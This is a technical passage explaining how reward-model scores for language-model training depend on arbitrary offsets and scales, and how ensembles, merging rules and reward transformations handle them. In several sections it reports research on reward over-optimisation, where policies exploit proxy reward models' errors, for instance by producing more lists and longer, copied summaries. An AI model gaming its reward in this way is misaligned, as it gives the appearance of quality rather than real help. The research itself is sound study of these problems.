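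If the developers first subtract a per-prompt baseline of −5 from the reward model's scores, the finished responses score 2, 0 and −2. A fixed reward of −3 then ranks the unfinished response last, with an advantage of −2.25. As before, subtracting the baseline after assigning the fixed reward wouldn't help.

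## Why can raw scores from two reward models not be compared?

Suppose reward model A scores two responses to the same prompt 2 and 1, while reward model B scores them −3 and −5. B's lower scores do not mean that it rated both responses badly, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the two scores. That difference is 1 for A and 2 for B, so A predicts that 73.1% of people would choose the first response, and B predicts 88.1%. B therefore implies a stronger preference for the first response, even though it gives that response a lower score than A does.

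### What decides where a model's scores settle?

Preference data leave the offset free, but a trained network still has to output particular numbers, so something else must fix it. Start with b, the bias in the linear head. If a pair's scores differ by d, raising the chosen score lowers the loss at a rate of 1 − σ(d), and raising the rejected score increases it at the same rate. Raising b raises both scores equally, so

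∂loss/∂b = −(1 − σ(d)) + (1 − σ(d)) = 0.

The bias b cancels in every pair, so the pairwise loss never moves it from its initial value. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, can pull b towards zero, but only very slowly. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model with a learning rate of 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ and a weight decay of 0.1. With the usual form of weight decay, that run's 2,620 steps would shrink a bias by at most about 0.1%.

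Some reward models have no bias term. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) defines the score as w · h(x, y). The average score is then w · h̄, where h̄ is the average hidden state. A new head starts with random weights, so the starting average depends on the random seed. If the entries of w are independent, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.02, and h̄ has a Euclidean length of 60, the starting average has a standard deviation of 0.02 × 60 = 1.2 across seeds.

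Training then moves the average as a side effect of learning to rank. One gradient step of size η on a single pair adds η(1 − σ(d))(h⁺ − h⁻) to w, where h⁺ and h⁻ are the hidden states of the chosen and rejected responses. The average score therefore changes by

η(1 − σ(d)) · (h⁺ − h⁻) · h̄.

If chosen responses tend to differ from rejected ones in the direction of h̄, these changes add up and the average score drifts upwards, with nothing in the loss to stop it. Training also changes the hidden states, which can move the average up or down. This helps explain why the average scores of Huang and colleagues' reward models varied so much between random seeds. The scale of the scores also varies between models, because cleaner labels or longer training produce larger score gaps.

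### How far apart are released models?

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, used ten released reward models to score every possible one-token reply to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" These are the results for six of the models, over the tokens that all ten share:

| Reward model | Mean score | Standard deviation |
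|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | −30.4 | 3.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | −9.3 | 1.0 |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | 16.6 | 3.1 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 0.03 | under 0.04 |

The first two models have the same developer, base model and size, yet the average reply scores 21 points higher under the second, a gap of six times the first model's standard deviation. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski list the two models with means closest to zero, URM and ArmoRM, as trained on ratings of single responses, which do constrain the offset. One-token replies are unusual text, and they all answer one prompt, so each mean includes the model's offset for that prompt. Ordinary responses would give different means.

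Score gaps can vary even more. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) scored pairs of sentences about people's jobs that differed only in the pronoun. The average gap per occupation was 26.975 for Eurus-RM-7B and 0.002 for ArmoRM, a ratio of more than 13,000. Ghazaryan and Dönmez attribute this ratio to the models' scales, so it doesn't measure how much more biased Eurus is. They compare models only by measures that use the direction of each gap. Eurus gave the female version the higher score in about 65% of pairs, compared with 51% for ArmoRM.

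Using only the direction of each score gap also has a weakness, because a tiny gap counts as much as a large one. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez rescored identical inputs with a different batch size, numerical noise alone reversed 2% to 20% of the pronoun comparisons, depending on the model.

### Which comparisons hold up?

A comparison between two models is safe if we can add offsets to one model's scores, or multiply them all by a positive number, without changing the result.

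| Comparison | Do offsets change it? | Does scale change it? | Safe with raw scores? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward in two training runs that use different reward models | Yes | Yes | No |
| One cut-off for both models' scores | Yes | Yes | No |
| Size of the gap between two responses to one prompt | No | Yes | No |
| Win rate: the share of prompts on which a new policy's response outscores the old policy's | No | No | Yes |
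| Pairwise accuracy: the share of pairs in which the response people preferred scores higher | No | No | Yes |
| Rank correlation within each prompt | No | No | Yes |
| Rank correlation over responses to many prompts | Prompt offsets do | No | No |

With a cut-off of 0, model A would keep both responses in the opening example and model B would keep neither. Developers who switch models can instead keep the same share of responses, such as the top-scoring 30%. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski did this with six released reward models and judged each selection by human ratings of helpfulness from 0 to 4. The selections averaged between 3.20 and 3.33, while a random selection would average 2.83. These averages can be compared because people, not the reward models, supplied the ratings.

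Average rewards are harder to rescue. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) compares training runs that used several kinds of reward, and it first rescales the rewards within each kind:

R_norm = (R − min R) / (max R − min R).

The best run with each kind of reward then gets 1 and the worst gets 0, however good they are. Rewards of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 become 0, 0.5 and 1, and so do rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. These rescaled values show how a run did relative to others with the same kind of reward, but not which kind produced the better policy. The paper also reports accuracy, where available, to make that comparison.

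*Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) rescales each reward model's scores with the same formula and then records which of two responses scores higher. The rescaling never changes which response scores higher, so it is unnecessary here.

Win rates don't depend on a reward model's offset or scale, but comparing them across reward models can still mislead us about which policy is better. Suppose one policy beats the starting model on 70% of prompts according to A, and another does so on 60% according to B. The first policy's win rate may be higher because A's scores rise with something easy to produce, such as length. To find out which policy is better, we need to score both with the same judge.

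### Is it enough to centre both models on the same responses?

Suppose models A and B each score two limericks and two answers to a tax question, and we subtract each model's average over all four:

| Response | A | B | A, centred | B, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limerick 1 | 2 | −3 | −0.5 | 3 |
| Limerick 2 | 1 | −5 | −1.5 | 1 |
| Tax answer 1 | 4 | −7 | 1.5 | −1 |
| Tax answer 2 | 3 | −9 | 0.5 | −3 |

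Both models now average zero, but A's highest score goes to a tax answer and B's to a limerick. The two models still agree on which limerick and which tax answer is better. They differ in their prompt offsets, which subtracting a single average from all of a model's scores can't remove. If we subtract each prompt's own average instead, A gives 0.5 and −0.5 on both prompts, and B gives 1 and −1. Only the scale still differs, and dividing each model's scores by their standard deviation makes the two sets identical.

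Two real models would still differ, because they rank some responses differently. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski retrained some of their own reward models with the same settings, the new models ordered only 81% to 85% of pairs of responses to the same prompt the same way as the originals. Centring and rescaling can't raise that figure, since neither changes the order within a pair.

Reward models built on different base models can diverge much further. Christian and colleagues compared two reward models from one developer, one built on Gemma 2 and the other on Llama 3.2. The highest-scoring reply was "LOVE" for the Gemma model and "freedom" for the Llama model. The Gemma model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama model gave its lowest mostly to fragments of computer code.

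### Linking two scales through shared responses

If two models largely agree, shared responses can link their scales, much as exam boards link two versions of a test through questions that appear in both. We score the same responses with both models and fit

r_B(x, y) ≈ a(x) + s · r_A(x, y),

with one slope s and a separate offset a(x) for each prompt. In the example, s = 2, and the offsets are −7 for the limericks and −15 for the tax answers. The separate offsets matter a great deal. The best single straight line through all four points has a slope of −1.2, which wrongly suggests that the models disagree.

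With real data the points don't lie exactly on a line, and the right slope s depends on what the conversion is for. Least squares gives the best prediction of B's scores from A's, but it pulls predictions towards the average. With a correlation of 0.8, a response one standard deviation above average under A gets a predicted score 0.8 standard deviations above average under B. Using that score to predict A's gives only 0.64. If we set s to the ratio of the two models' standard deviations within prompts, converting a score to the other scale and back returns the original.

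Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed a common scale to study what happens when a policy over-optimises an imperfect reward model. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human labellers. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels for pairs of responses, then optimised policies against a proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

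They first shifted each model's scores so that the starting policy's responses averaged zero. One constant per model is enough for this purpose as long as the starting and optimised policies answer the same prompts, because any prompt offset then changes both policies' averages by the same amount.

Gao and colleagues set the scale of the gold scores by giving them a variance of 1. They used a different method for the proxies, whose training labels always favoured the response with the higher gold score and so did not show how large the gap was. They multiplied each proxy's scores by the number that made its predicted probabilities best fit labels that reflected the gold model's confidence, on pairs held out from training.

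They made these adjustments after the experiments. Rescaling the rewards beforehand would not have changed the best-of-n results, and they expected it to have little effect on reinforcement learning, because the Adam optimiser adjusts for the size of the loss. That reasoning applies to most of their runs, which had no KL penalty. With a penalty, a larger reward scale would have let the policy move further from its starting point.

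Standardising gives every model's scores the same spread, whereas fitting probabilities gives less accurate models smaller gaps between scores. Suppose a proxy's gaps are all the same size. If they point in the right direction 60% of the time, the best-fitting gap is log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. If they do so 90% of the time, it is log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeat the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They also measure gains from the reference policy, but they divide gold scores by a fixed standard deviation and each proxy's scores by its own. Their theory also expresses gains in standard deviations. If gold rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, a policy with a KL divergence of K from the reference policy can gain at most s√(2K). For K = 2, the limit is two standard deviations,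 whatever the gold model's raw scores are.

Standard deviations also help when the scores come from different kinds of model. The paper by Razin and colleagues that leaves out the bias compares ordinary reward models with implicit ones, which score a response by β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), where π is a language model trained on preferences. Doubling β doubles every gap without changing any ranking, so it makes no sense to compare a raw gap from an implicit model with one from an ordinary model. Dividing each gap by the standard deviation of that model's scores cancels β.

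Standardising should use the standard deviation within prompts, because prompt offsets inflate the overall standard deviation. Even then, standardising doesn't make the distributions the same shape. Skewness, a measure of lopsidedness, ranged from 0.07 to 1.76 in Christian and colleagues' ten models, so a score two standard deviations above the mean is rarer under some models than others.

### Do the gaps match people's choices?

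Dividing by standard deviations puts two models' gaps in similar units, but we still don't know how often people would choose the higher-scoring response. For that, the models must be calibrated. A reward model is calibrated if, among all pairs for which it predicts a 73% chance that the first response wins, the first response wins 73% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. If A and B are both calibrated to the same group of labelers, a gap of 1 in either model means that those labelers choose the higher-scoring response 73% of the time. The models' offsets don't affect this because they cancel in every prediction.

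To check a reward model's calibration, we group held-out pairs by predicted probability and compare that probability with how often people chose the predicted response. Eurus-RM-7B would almost certainly fail this check on the pronoun pairs, because a score gap of 27 implies odds of about 500 billion to one that a person would choose one pronoun over the other. If all of a model's score gaps are too large by the same factor, multiplying its scores by a single number corrects them, as in Gao and colleagues' treatment of the proxies.

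Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, found that reward models' calibration correlates strongly but not perfectly with their benchmark accuracy. A model can rank every pair correctly but be poorly calibrated because the gaps between its scores are the wrong size. A model that gives every response the same score predicts 50% for every pair, which is calibrated if the pairs are in random order, but its scores don't distinguish good responses from bad.

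A model can also be calibrated overall while making errors that average out. Thies and colleagues give the example of a weather forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain on two kinds of day, when the true chances are 20% and 40%. A reward model could similarly be overconfident about tax answers and underconfident about limericks.

Two calibrated models can give the same pair different score gaps. Suppose A and B favour the same response in each of 100 pairs. A predicts that people will choose the favoured response 73% of the time in every pair, while B predicts 88% for half of the pairs and 58% for the rest. If people choose as B predicts, they choose the favoured response 73% of the time overall, so both models are calibrated, but B better distinguishes close choices from clear ones. B's wider gap in the opening example might reflect this ability or longer training. Held-out human choices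 could help to tell which.

### Distances that ignore offset and scale

Sometimes researchers want a single number for how much two reward functions differ. EPIC, a distance that Gleave and colleagues proposed for reinforcement learning in general, first puts each reward function into a standard form that potential shaping can't change. It then takes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two standard forms, which ignores any remaining constant and the scale, and computes

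D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 when ρ = 1 and 1 when ρ = −1. For a language model that gets one score per response, potential shaping adds the same constant to every score for a given prompt, so subtracting each prompt's average score gives the standard form. In the example with limericks and tax answers, the raw scores have a correlation of −0.6, which would give a distance of 0.89. Subtracting the prompt averages raises the correlation to 1 and reduces the distance to 0.

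STARC, a later family of distances, also puts each reward function in a standard form, then divides it by its size and measures the distance between the results. Its standard form removes one more freedom, which Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution. If an action can lead to either of two states, we can raise the reward for reaching one and lower it for the other so that the action's expected reward stays the same, which leaves every policy's average return unchanged. This freedom disappears for language models because a finished response has only one outcome. If we measure size by Euclidean length, half the distance between the two standardised sets of scores equals D.

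These distances can detect differences that rank correlation misses. In an earlier example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 put three responses in the same order as scores of 2, 1.9 and 0 but led to a different best policy. The rank correlation between the two sets is 1, while D is 0.24. Rank correlation is therefore better for best-of-n, which depends only on the order, and D is more informative for training with a KL penalty.

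Both measures depend on which responses we use to compute them. Two models may agree closely on the starting policy's responses but disagree on what the policy writes after long training against one of them. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score at first rose with the proxy score, then fell with further optimisation while the proxy score kept rising.

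## What goes wrong when scores are transformed or several reward models are combined?

Suppose reward models A and B score two responses to one prompt, and we merge their scores by taking either the mean or the minimum. B's offset is arbitrary, so we can add 10 to both of its scores and merge again:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | Response 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | Response 2 |
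| Mean of A and B | 1.5 | 1 | Response 1 |
| Minimum of A and B | 0 | 1 | Response 2 |
| B + 10 | 10 | 11 | Response 2 |
| Mean of A and B + 10 | 6.5 | 6 | Response 1 |
| Minimum of A and B + 10 | 3 | 1 | Response 1 |

The response with the highest minimum score changes from the second to the first, although B's preferences haven't changed. After the shift, A's score is always the lower one, so the minimum depends only on A. The response with the highest mean stays the same because both means rise by 5. In general, offsets change a weighted sum by w_A · C_A(x) + w_B · C_B(x), which is the same for every response to the prompt.

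The median fails in the same way. If a third model scores the two responses 0.5 and 2, the medians are 0.5 and 1, so the second response wins. Adding 10 to B's scores changes the medians to 3 and 2, so the first response wins.

Some developers use the mean minus the standard deviation, to penalise responses on which the models disagree. With two models this equals the minimum, because the standard deviation of two numbers is half the gap between them. With three models, raising one model's score can lower the result. If two models score a response 0 and the third scores it 10, the mean minus the standard deviation is −1.38. If the third model's score rises to 11, the result falls to −1.52. A large enough offset in one model therefore reverses the effect of that model's preferences on the combined score.

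The mean, however, can favour a different response when one model's scores are rescaled. If we multiply B's original scores by 3, they become 0 and 3, the means become 1.5 and 2, and the second response wins.

| Rule for merging scores within one prompt | Can an offset in one model change the ranking? | Can rescaling one model change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean or weighted sum | No | Yes |
| Minimum, median, or mean minus standard deviation | Yes | Yes |
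| Minimum after subtracting each model's score for a reference response | No | Yes |
| Sum of scores standardised within the prompt | No | No |
| Sum of ranks | No | No |

Subtracting each model's score for a reference response stops offsets from affecting the minimum, but the result then depends on which response is the reference. If response 2 is the reference, A's scores become 2 and 0 and B's become −1 and 0, so the minimum picks response 2. If response 1 is the reference, it picks response 1. The rule picks the reference unless every model scores the alternative higher, which may be what a cautious developer wants.

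The same problem can arise when the minimum is over groups of people. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) learn a separate Bradley-Terry reward model for each group, then repeatedly train the policy for whichever group currently has the lowest average reward. The published procedure doesn't set the models' zero points. If one group's model scored everything 10 points higher, the other group would probably always have the lower average, and the policy would be trained only for that group. In one test with two groups, the method's policy beat the starting model 57% of the time on average, compared with 50.5% for a policy trained on a single reward model when one group outnumbered the other ten to one in the data. Measuring each group's gain over the starting policy would remove the offsets, but not the difference in scale.

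### Do ensembles of reward models help?

Developers combine reward models mainly because a policy can exploit the errors of a single one, and they hope that different models make different errors. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested this in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and summarising news without factual errors.

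The 25 models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. The largest ones picked the preferred Reddit summary 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points between models. But when two of them each chose the best of 16 new summaries, they picked the same one only 40% of the time if they came from different pretraining runs, and 57% of the time if they shared one. Two models choosing at random would agree about 6% of the time.

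This disagreement is real, because an offset can't change which summary a model ranks first. Raw scores are a poor guide to disagreement because they depend on the offsets. In the opening example, A and B seem to agree on response 2, which both score 1, and to differ by 3 on response 1. After the shift, they differ by 10 on response 2 and by 7 on response 1. Whatever the offsets, A puts response 1 ahead of response 2 by 2 points, while B puts it behind by 1.

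Offsets also don't affect score gains. With the largest models on Reddit posts, taking the best of 64 samples instead of a single sample raised the average score by 2.21, as measured by the reward model used for selection. The gain was 1.96 when measured by reward models from the same pretraining run and 1.68 when measured by models from other runs. Some shortfall is inevitable, since selecting by a model's scores tends to favour responses it overrates. The larger shortfall across pretraining runs shows that models from the same run share more of their errors.

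The reward models' rankings of the policy's summaries became less correlated as reinforcement learning went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak. Eisenstein and colleagues computed the rank correlation within each prompt, so offsets can't affect it either.

They then built ensembles of five. For the minimum and the median to mean anything, they trained the preference-based models with the penalty that pulls each pair's scores towards a sum of zero. A larger reward model judged how often the best of 64 Reddit summaries beat the starting policy's output:

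| Largest reward models | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% |
| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| Minimum | 86.8% | 88.3% |

A single reward model reached 85.3%. Varying the pretraining seed helped more than the choice of merging rule. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, although the more cautious rules did slightly better with the smallest models on this task. The penalty can't remove every offset on new prompts, and the remaining offsets would hurt the other three rules but not the mean, so it is unclear whether caution itself is unhelpful. Subtracting each model's score for a common reference from its other scores before merging would test this.

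Ensembles also made policy training more robust. With the smallest reward models on the assistant task, reducing the weight of the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.025 lowered the evaluator's average score from 1.03 to −0.35 for policies trained on a single reward model. For policies trained on the mean score of five models with different pretraining seeds, it fell only from 1.75 to 1.22.

Some faults persisted in every ensemble because all its members rewarded them, so combining their scores couldn't reveal the error. About 8% of the assistant responses in the preference data were lists, but after training with the ensemble, roughly 50% of the policy's responses were. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied more from the post. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which left fewer chances for error.

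*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple, 2026) proves a theorem about the mean of n reward models drawn independently from the same training procedure. Let r̄ be the average of all the models that the procedure could produce. As n grows, the true reward of the best policy for the ensemble approaches that of the best policy for r̄, and the bound on the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If r̄ equals the true reward, the ensemble's best policy approaches the ideal policy. If the models share a bias, r̄ contains it, and adding models only brings the policy closer to the best one for the biased reward. A shared prompt offset is the exception because it doesn't change the best policy.

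### Adding scores for different qualities

The models in an ensemble are all meant to measure the same thing. Developers also add scores for different qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, weighting each score by how much the quality matters. A weight on a raw score means little unless you know the score's scale. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), which trains image generators, combines a Bradley-Terry preference score with the result of a 0-or-1 checklist. It finds that the reward that varies most dominates the sum, which makes the weights very hard to tune.

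*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a method from Nvidia, standardises each reward within the group of responses to a prompt before weighting and adding them. This removes each reward's offset and scale. A last step rescales the sums across the batch. In tests on tool use, mathematics and programming, GDPO did better than applying GRPO to the raw sum, with accuracy on AIME competition problems up to 6.3% higher. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, training on either of two rewards alone made the other worse, while GDPO improved both.

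Standardising also discards how strongly each model favours a response. In the opening example, A's gap of 2 and B's opposing gap of 1 become the same size, so the two responses tie.

It also changes what the weights mean. Suppose two tests each award 1 point, and four responses to one prompt get these results:

| Response | Test 1 | Test 2 | Raw sum | Sum after standardising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
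| P | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Q | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.42 |
| R | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.42 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.58 |

P gets more credit because it passed the test that fewer responses passed. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that responses with equal weighted sums generally don't get equal credit under this kind of normalisation, and counts this as an advantage because it preserves more information about each reward. But it is a distortion if a developer chose equal weights because both tests matter equally. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects that normalising and then adding still weights the rewards implicitly, and that conflicting objectives still interfere with each other.

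The effect of standardising also depends on which responses are used to calculate the mean and standard deviation. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) standardises each reward over the whole batch. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) calculates the conversion once, from the starting policy's responses, so that it doesn't drift during training. Neither approach sets a separate zero for each prompt. The remaining prompt offsets cancel when the summed rewards are used to rank responses to the same prompt, but they still inflate the standard deviation that each reward is divided by. A reward with large prompt offsets therefore has less influence than its weight suggests.

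Other ways of combining scores also have drawbacks. *Inference-Time Scaling for Joint Audio-Video Generation* (2026) notes that adding ranks discards the size of the differences between scores, and that rescaling scores to the range from 0 to 1 is sensitive to outliers. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), a system for ordering lists of items, rescales scores to that range within each group and then takes a weighted geometric mean, so that a high score on one objective can't easily make up for a low one on another. For example, scores of 1 and 0.1 have a higher ordinary mean than two scores of 0.5 (0.55 against 0.5) but a lower geometric mean (0.32 against 0.5). Because the worst response in each group is assigned 0, a good response can still score near 0 if the others are excellent.

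Weights can also fail to balance objectives whose rewards are on the same scale. Liu and colleagues found that if one objective is much easier than another, the policy often concentrates on the easy one whatever the weights. They therefore give the easy reward only when the hard reward reaches a threshold. This works well if the hard reward comes from a program that checks the answer. But if it is a Bradley-Terry score, an offset that varies by prompt could put every response above the threshold on one prompt and every response below it on another.

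### Why a curved transformation needs a zero point

A threshold is one example of a non-linear transformation, and all such transformations depend on C(x). Suppose we replace each score r with g(r). For an offset to have no effect on the best policy under a KL penalty, we need

g(r₁ + C) − g(r₂ + C) = g(r₁) − g(r₂)

for all scores and every C. Among increasing functions, only straight lines satisfy this.

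With g(r) = log σ(r) and β = 1, the transformed scores of two responses that score 2 and 1 differ by 0.19, so training multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response by 1.2. If the reward model had added 10 to both scores, training would hardly change the odds. If it had subtracted 10, training would multiply them by 2.7. All three versions of the reward model fit the preference data equally well.

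Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, solve this by deriving the transformation from a definition of success. Their ideal policy samples from the reference policy on condition that the response is good. By Bayes' rule, that policy is proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · p(good | x, y).

They allow a power of 1/β on the probability, to control how strongly it counts. By the earlier formula, the best policy for a transformed score u(x, y) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(u(x, y)/β), so the two match if

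u(x, y) = log p(good | x, y).

They then call a response good if a person would prefer it to a chosen reference response y_ref. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability of that, and so

u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref)).

The prompt offset cancels when the reference score is subtracted, before the transformation is applied. The transformed score rises almost one for one with the raw score when the raw score is far below the reference, and levels off just below zero when it is far above.

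This reduces how much the policy gains from improving an already good response. Suppose people prefer one response to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. Their raw scores differ by log(0.999/0.001) − log(0.99/0.01) = 2.31, so with β = 1 training multiplies the odds of the second response relative to the first by about 10. With the transformed scores, it multiplies them by only 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. Wang and colleagues doubt that a reward model can reliably tell two such responses apart. If they are right, the factor of 10 mostly amplifies noise.

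The transformation also gives a reason for adding scores. If judgements on different qualities are independent once the prompt and response are given, the probability that a response is good in every respect is a product, and its logarithm is a sum:

u(x, y) = Σᵢ log σ(rᵢ(x, y) − rᵢ(x, y_ref,i)).

Suppose one response beats the reference with probability 0.9 on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another does so with probabilities 0.45 and 0.99. Measured relative to the reference, each response's raw scores sum to 4.39. The chance of being good on both counts is 0.81 for the first and 0.45 for the second, so the transformed scores favour the first by a factor of 1.8. Subtracting the reference's score removes each model's offset but not its scale. Doubling a model's scores would change 0.9 into 0.99, so the probabilities are only as good as the model's calibration.

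Wang and colleagues trained policies for helpfulness, for harmlessness and for both. At equal KL divergence from the starting policy, training on the transformed scores gave better results than training on raw ones. For the policies trained for both, the baseline was the best of nine weightings of the raw scores. Policies trained on the transformed scores also used fewer lists and less often just told people to consult a professional. Centring alone made no difference, as expected from the earlier proof, and taking the log-sigmoid of uncentred scores gave worse results than using raw scores.

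### Other curves

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, leave out the logarithm. Their reward, Preference As Reward (PAR), is σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref)), averaged over one or more reference responses. It is the predicted chance that a person prefers the policy's response to the reference, so it lies between 0 and 1.

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrow from economics the idea that an extra loaf of bread matters more to a hungry person than to a full one. With their best settings, the transformed score is 2(r − τ) up to a threshold τ and log(r − τ + 1) above it. The table shows how much each method pays for one more point of raw score:

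| Score relative to the reference or threshold | Log-sigmoid | PAR | Utility-inspired |
|---|---|---|---|
| From −5 to −4 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 2 |
| From −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 1.41 |
| From 4 to 5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.18 |

All three add little reward for improving excellent responses, but PAR also adds little for improving terrible ones. This matters less if the reference comes from the starting policy, because most responses then begin near the steep part of the curve.

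Fu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model with PPO and measured how often it beat its starting point on AlpacaEval 2.0, after adjusting for length:

| Reward | After one pass through the data | At the best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Log-sigmoid of centred score | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

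PAR delays the collapse, so developers don't need to stop training at exactly the right moment, but it doesn't produce a better policy than the raw score does at its best. Some of the benefit probably comes from scale. The slope of PAR's curve never exceeds 1/4, which makes the KL penalty at least four times as strong relative to the reward. Rescaling by the running minimum and maximum, which is linear at any given moment, did nearly as well after one pass. But PAR held up over two passes and the rescaled reward didn't, so the curve's shape seems to help too.

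The log-sigmoid's decline does not necessarily contradict Wang and colleagues' results, because they compared policies at equal KL divergence, whereas Fu and colleagues compared them after equal training. Fu and colleagues also set the reference at the 85th percentile of the starting policy's scores. The log-sigmoid is nearly a straight line below such a high reference, so it would have acted like the raw score for much of training.

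PAR needed only one reference response per prompt, while a sigmoid with no reference did much worse. Maura-Rivero and colleagues still use a fixed threshold, τ, on the raw score. They transformed only the harmlessness score, added the untransformed helpfulness score to it, and chose τ = 0 after trying several values. A language model compared their policy with one trained on the plain sum of the two scores. Excluding ties, it rated their policy more harmless in 75% of comparisons and more helpful in 52%.

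Searching for τ can compensate for a reward model's global offset, which may be why zero worked, but not for offsets that vary by prompt. With τ = 0, harmlessness scores of 1 and −1 become 0.69 and −2, a gap of 2.69. If the reward model adds 10 to both scores, the gap shrinks to 0.18, and harmlessness has little influence on that prompt. Maura-Rivero and colleagues say that choosing the threshold needs more research. Subtracting a reference score before the transformation would remove the dependence on offsets.

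### The reference decides what is good enough

When a transformation flattens out above the reference, the reference sets the score at which a response counts as good enough. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variants of "I can't answer that" as the reference, so a response that is already clearly more harmless than a refusal gains almost no reward from becoming safer still. Almost any attempt at an answer is more helpful than a refusal, so for helpfulness they used the 85th percentile of the starting policy's scores, estimated separately for each prompt from 64 sampled responses.

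When they trained for helpfulness and harmlessness together, they lowered the references. They used the median for both in best-of-n sampling, but for reinforcement learning they raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile to put more emphasis on helpfulness. The references acted like the weights in an ordinary sum. For a response z points above the reference, the slope of the log-sigmoid is 1 − σ(z), which is 0.5 at the reference and 0.05 three points above it. Lowering the harmlessness reference by 3 points would therefore make further gains in harmlessness count about a tenth as much for a response that was exactly at the old reference.

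A percentile also sets a standard that depends on how good the starting policy is. If nearly all of its 64 answers to a tax question are wrong, the answer at the 85th percentile may be wrong too, and a new answer can count as good when it is only slightly less wrong.

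## Can one reward model's scores be compared across prompts?

Developers who filter training data often pool the responses to many prompts and keep those with the highest scores. Which responses they keep depends on the prompt offsets C(x), which the pairwise loss never checks. Suppose a reward model scores two limericks and two answers to a tax question, and we keep the top half:

| | Limerick 1 | Limerick 2 | Tax answer 1 | Tax answer 2 | Kept |
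|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | Limerick 1 and tax answer 1 |
| Tax scores + 4 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 4 | Both tax answers |
| Tax scores − 4 | 3 | 1 | −2 | −4 | Both limericks |

All three sets of scores fit same-prompt comparisons equally well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, therefore calls a reward model's zero level arbitrary for each prompt. However, recent experiments suggest that filtering by raw score chooses among prompts better than chance. It would choose more or less at random if the offsets of trained networks were arbitrary in practice too.

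Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) avoided comparing scores across prompts in *RAFT*, partly because reward models learn only from same-prompt comparisons. They fine-tuned a language model on the highest-scoring of its own responses to each prompt. Meta's Llama 3 team did use a cut-off. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), they counted a training example as high quality if its reward score was in the top quarter or if a Llama model gave it full marks, though the two measures often gave different results.

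Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *CoT-Self-Instruct*, ran into this problem when filtering prompts written by a language model. They scored each prompt by the lowest reward among several sampled responses. Applying a single cut-off changed the mix of topics, because each topic had its own distribution of scores. They instead generated 32 prompts from each pair of examples and kept the one with the highest score. The 32 prompts cover similar subjects, so their offsets are probably more alike, but each prompt still has its own offset.

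### Removing the offsets made selection worse

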